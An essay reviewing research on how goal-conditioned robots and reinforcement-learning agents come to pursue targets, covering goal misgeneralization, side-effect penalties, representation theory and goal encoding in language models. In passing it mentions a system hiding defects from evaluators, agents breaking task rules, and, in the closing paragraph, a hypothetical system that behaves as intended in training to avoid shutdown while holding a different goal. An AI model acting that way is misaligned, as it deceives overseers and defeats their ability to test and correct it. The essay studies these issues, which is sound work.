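Showing the robot several acceptable outcomes can help separate what matters from what doesn't. If the mug is on the shelf in every picture but the lamp is on in only half of them, the lamp probably doesn't matter. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, gave an agent 200 successful final states per task and trained it to predict and maximise its chance of reaching such a state. It learned several simulated tasks, such as hammering a nail, on which the comparison methods made no progress. It also learned to reach an object from images, even though the object's size changed in every attempt and the agent could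 never reproduce any of its examples exactly. However, each policy learned only one task, and harder tasks from images remained difficult.

The examples still leave something open, because how often a state appears among them depends on what the person usually does as well as on what counts as success. With $U$ for the person who provides the examples, the chance that state $s$ is a success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid \text{success})}{p_U(s)}\; P_U(\text{success})$$

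The examples give the numerator, but not $p_U(s)$, which is how often the person visits that state overall. The usual solution assumes that the person visits states as often as the robot does. Suppose 80% of the examples show objects on a high shelf and 20% on a low one, because the person is tall, while the robot's data have the opposite proportions. The robot would estimate that the high shelf is 16 times as likely to count as success, even if the person likes both equally. Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a cautious version that assumes the worst possible $p_U(s)$, which encourages the robot to reach many of the examples, not just the easy ones.

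### Clues in the room itself

People arrange their homes the way they like them, so the state of a room when a robot arrives is evidence of their preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still unbroken, so she has probably been avoiding it.

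Their algorithm considers possible preferences $\theta$ and sums over everything Alice might have done to leave the room in its current state $s_0$:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

It picks the $\theta$ that makes the current state most likely, and adds this inferred reward to the stated task's reward. Shah and colleagues compared it with two penalties for *side effects*, changes the task doesn't require. One penalises any difference from the starting state. The other, called relative reachability, penalises making states harder to reach than they would be if the robot had done nothing.

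| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for differences | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, without being asked | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
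| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalty for differences led the robot to break the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. Neither penalty could lead the robot to make helpful changes, such as putting a new battery in the train. The inferred preferences failed when Alice would never have walked near the vase, because an intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it.

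These tests used small simulated worlds, and the algorithm had a complete model of how they worked and a list of the relevant features. The clues were also unusually clear in every test except the last, which the algorithm failed. A real kitchen contains many things that nobody chose, such as a dripping tap, and a robot would struggle to tell neglect from preference.

### Penalties and questions

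A side-effect penalty requires much less information about people. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the common approach of comparing the world with a baseline in which the agent does nothing. The size of the penalty is difficult to set. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) contrasts breaking a vase to save time with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task. The penalty therefore has to outweigh the small gain from saving time, but not the large gain from making the omelette.

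When someone can list the forbidden steps in advance, penalising them directly seems to work well, at least for software agents. In *RLVP* (2026), agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve simulated office tasks but broke rules, such as having to check a condition before acting. Penalising violations brought them close to zero while success stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they weren't avoiding violations by doing less.

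The most direct remedy is to ask the person which shelf they meant, but an agent has to learn when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained software agents partly on examples of wrong tool calls and tested them on requests with an ambiguous contact. None of the versions learned to ask. The paper cites earlier work that trained agents on dialogues with clarifying questions, and concludes that agents need such positive examples. A robot trained only on recordings of completed tasks has no examples of someone stopping to ask, so it would probably pick a shelf without asking.

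## What makes a vector stand for one target rather than another

Suppose a robot trains in a kitchen where a lamp always stands on the top shelf. It gets a reward whenever a mug ends up within 5 cm of a measured spot on that shelf, which happens to be beside the lamp. Its goal input is the embedding of a photograph of the finished scene. Later, someone moves the lamp to the bottom shelf. The owner wants the mug out of the cat's reach and gives the robot one of the old photographs, but the robot puts the mug on the bottom shelf, beside the lamp.

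There are at least four answers to what the vector stood for:

1. It stood for the input that the encoder received, which is the whole photographed scene, lamp included.
2. It stood for what training rewarded under that vector, which is a mug within 5 cm of the measured spot.
3. It stood for what the policy brings about when it receives the vector, which is a mug beside the lamp.
4. It stood for what the user meant, which is a mug that the cat can't reach.

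While the lamp stayed on the top shelf, all four answers fitted every successful attempt, so nobody had to choose between them.

### Where each answer fails

A goal vector seems to have a target only once a policy has learned to use it. In the maze experiments, random goal codes guided the policy about as well as learned vectors, because training had paired each code with routes to one place. When a vector encodes a photograph, the photograph is the obvious choice of target, but some goal vectors don't come from an input at all. RIG draws its practice goals at random from a distribution, and a higher-level policy can output a goal vector directly. An encoder can also give two different photographs the same vector, which would then have two targets if the encoded input determined the target.

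"What training rewarded" covers random codes and sampled goals, but it can mean either the rule that the engineer wrote or the attempts that earned a reward. The rule refers only to the measured spot, while in the rewarded attempts the mug was near that spot, on the top shelf and beside the lamp. The network never receives the rule, only the rewards it produced, so the training data can fit several targets even when the rule specifies one.

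Taken literally, the third answer makes failure impossible, because if the gripper drops the mug, the target would be a mug on the floor. A better version counts only outcomes that the policy reaches reliably from many starting points. Under this version, a robot that drops one mug in ten still has the shelf as its target. If a robot follows the lamp from shelf to shelf, its target is the lamp. The target this version assigns can depend on the scene, though. In the target-replacement tests, an arm told to fetch the milk usually went to the scene's familiar object instead.

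If the user's intention determines the target, any stage of the system can get the target wrong. When an imperceptible change to a goal image makes a planner fail, for example, the user still means the same scene. But suppose a second person supplies the same photograph because the mug looks nice where it is. The vector and the robot's behaviour are the same for both people, so the two targets differ only in what each person meant. The user's intention is the right standard for judging the robot, but it doesn't explain what the robot does.

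*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses three similar categories for AI systems in general. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they train on, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation is the paper's term for a gap between the design objective and the revealed objective. The system still acts competently in a new situation, but it pursues something that merely accompanied the goal in training.

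### The coin and the wall

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. It trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

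Success rates can hide this, because an agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

The agent might have been heading for the wall or moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

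However, this agent has two parts, an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates their value during training. The critic gave high values to images from the end of the level, with no discernible difference between those that showed a coin and those that didn't. When the agent ran through the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the critic's estimates were tied to the wall and the actor moved right. A goal vector could likewise stand for one target in the value function and another in the policy, even if both were trained on the same rewards.

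Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved its performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask asked only after it had made mistakes. Their analysis suggests that the internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, in which case the network can't recognise that a coin in an unusual place matters.

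### Other features that came along with the goal

The first three experiments in this table are by Langosco and colleagues, and the rest are by Shah and colleagues.

| Task | In training | In the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Agent went to the corner |
| Find a yellow line in a maze | Only a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Agent chose the gem 89% of the time |
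| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Collect apples and avoid monsters | 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present | 200 steps | Agent kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner demonstrated the right order | The partner used a wrong order | Agent followed the partner |
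| Evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 | Ten examples, each with two unknowns | No unknowns | Language model asked "What's 6?" |

Neither choice in the gem experiment is obviously correct, because the rewards in training were consistent with the target being either a line or something yellow.

In the experiment with keys and chests, the agent got a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half of the keys were useless. The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

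The sphere agent received its past rewards as an observation, so it had the information it needed to correct itself. It still followed the partner, accumulated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. That is a failure of capability, since the agent no longer pursued anything competently.

An improvement in the agent's skill can also expose the gap. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down the whole forest, and it learned to leave some trees only after a long period of almost no reward.

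Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$, one in which the agent pursues some reward $R$ and one in which it follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. If the first explains the path better but the agent earns little of the intended reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. The likely alternatives follow from

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

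In a small gridworld, the test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing some goal, and a 7% probability that an agent that had only memorised a route was doing so. If "move right" and "go to the wall" predict the same path, observing that path can't change their relative probabilities. That requires a situation where they predict different paths, such as a level with a permeable wall. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

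More varied training often helps. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents pursued the coin much more often. Training on 100 steps instead of 25 fixed the shield problem. In the cheese maze, though, agents relied on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Designers also have to guess which features to vary. Shah and colleagues add that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so they are weak evidence of how common it is.

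None of these agents received a goal vector, but the same thing can happen to a policy that receives one. π0 apparently learned to treat "to the left of" as meaning a fixed part of the table, because the objects had always been in that part during training.

### Representations that direct

A useful account of what target a vector stands for has to allow for a policy that regularly misses that target. Philosophers have the same problem with thoughts and animal signals. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) starts with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is used for shopping, and in the list when it is used as an inventory. Millikan calls the first use *directive* and the second *descriptive*.

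A representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it towards making a certain condition true. Its function is roughly the effect that explains why representations of that type keep being produced. This effect can be rare. The eyeblink reflex exists because it keeps things out of the eye, even if most blinks are false alarms. A goal vector could therefore stand for the mug being on the shelf even if the robot usually drops the mug.

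A goal embedding is like Anscombe's grocery list, which can serve as a shopper's instructions or as a record of what he bought. RIG uses one encoder for the current frame and the goal, so the same vector can describe the scene in the policy's state input and specify the robot's target in its goal input. The vector's values don't determine which role it has. Millikan similarly holds that a representation has no content apart from how something uses it.

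Some representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it, and Millikan calls these pushmi-pullyu representations. A hen's food call signals to her chicks that there is food here and that they should come and eat it. The chicks respond directly, without first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat. Human intentions may be another example, because they guide people's actions and let people plan around what they are going to do. The subgoal images in π0.7 are somewhat similar, since each is both a prediction of the scene and a target for the policy.

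In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that combining this idea with the core of function-based theories like Millikan's makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. That would undermine one of the main reasons for introducing the category, but it wouldn't affect the claim that goal vectors are directive.

Millikan's theory is harder to apply to CoinRun. Training kept the weights that led to reward, and only the coin gave a reward, so one can argue that the agent's function was to reach the coin and that running past it would be a malfunction. This reading matches the engineers' view, but it gives the agent a target that its network may not represent and that doesn't help predict where the agent will go.

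### How finely behaviour can identify a goal

Even many experiments may not settle exactly what a goal includes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the example of a mouse that heads for some cheese. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A goal defined by the conditions $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ is hard to distinguish from one that also requires $p_{n+1}$. For example, if a robot always puts the mug on the shelf with its handle to the right, the handle's position may be part of the goal or just a result of how the robot grasps mugs.

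Rajcic and Søgaard don't think examining the network solves this. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because any such measure reflects only how well a chosen model fits the system.

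In one experiment, researchers trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then used probes to try to identify each classifier's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the experiment tested only a few ways of reading weights, and running the classifiers on a few examples would probably have revealed the task.

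Rajcic and Søgaard's point about fine distinctions is convincing, but their conclusion goes too far. The test with the permeable wall ruled out one specific description of the CoinRun agent's goal, and that result doesn't depend on which models anyone prefers. Even if there is no fact about whether a robot's target includes the angle of the handle, there may still be a fact that it follows the lamp. They themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools in suitable settings.

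Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that experimenters who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal. But this assumes, among other things, that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, which language models are unlikely to do. They therefore combine behavioural tests with probes of the network. In a language model that navigates a grid, they found a rough map of the agent's and the goal's positions. This helps distinguish a model that has lost track of the goal from one that is heading elsewhere, though finding the map doesn't show that the model uses it.

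### Targets that exist only in the user's model

It can also be unclear what the user's meaning refers to. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, models a person as an ideal reasoner who picks the action $A$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid do(A)\right]$$

where $u$ measures how much the person values an outcome. The variables $X$ belong to the person's own model of the world. Most of them are things that the person infers and doesn't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. In the kitchen, one of them is whether the cat can reach the mug.

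People want these things to be true, not just to look true. A system trained on how people rank pictures may learn to hide problems from the camera. For example, a robot could learn to turn a cracked mug so the crack faces away. The variables in a person's model may also correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A system that uses this person's model will make wrong predictions, and one that uses a better model may have no variable for ghosts' happiness. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, such variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

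In a reply to the post, Abram Demski argues that nobody should impose a general method of translation, because people have preferences about how to handle these cases. People have often found out that something they valued wasn't real, and a system should learn how they would, on reflection, want to deal with that. Demski adds that a system should use the person's beliefs as well as their values, since otherwise it may make plans the person has no reason to trust.

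Another reader objected that an advanced AI system will understand what people mean by ordinary English words. Wentworth answered that training must also make the system act on what people mean. VLAs have a simple version of this problem. A probe could read the new object's name from π0.5's activations while the arm reached for the old one.

A related problem arises when a system replaces its own model. Its goal is defined in terms of the old model's states, which the new model may not contain. De Blanc (2011) called this an *ontological crisis*. One remedy is to match each old state with the new states that behave most like it. This should work if the new model only adds detail, as a more detailed map does, but if the goal refers to something that doesn't exist, such as a ghost, even the best match may be meaningless. Another option is to define the goal in a coarse model that never changes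 and connect every new model to it, but this fails if the coarse model is wrong.

Retraining the encoder can change which target a stored goal vector stands for. RIG updates its encoder during practice, so a vector stored before an update may stand for a different scene afterward. This is easy to fix if someone saved the original image, because the updated encoder can process it again.

### Goals that a system forms itself

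No user supplies a goal that develops inside the network, so neither an encoded input nor a user's meaning can determine its target, and there is no photograph to encode again. That leaves the training history, the behaviour and the network's activations. Such a goal is also harder to experiment on. A researcher can replace a supplied vector and watch what changes, but has to find an internal goal before editing it. The internal goal may not have a separate representation at all, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't require one.

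In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a prompt listing several programming subtasks. They found 122 attention heads, the parts of the model that gather information from earlier tokens, whose outputs encoded the next subtask. From these outputs, they could usually describe the subtask before the model began writing its code. When they inserted the outputs into the model as it processed a program in another programming language, it usually wrote the same operation there.

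The encoding persisted while the model wrote the code. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the code so far, rather than carrying the encoding forward from token to token. When they changed what the attention heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different subtask. The model forms its own representation of the next step, but the target still comes from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't establish how a model would represent a goal that no prompt mentions.

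A policy may pursue other goals even when its goal input is well understood. In one of Arghal and colleagues' experiments, the prompt told the language model to reach a particular square in a grid that also contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the square in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Shah and colleagues describe a more extreme, hypothetical case, in which a system has a different goal but behaves exactly as intended during training because it would otherwise be shut down. Its response to every supplied goal could look perfect, and tests of what those goals stand for wouldn't reveal the other one.
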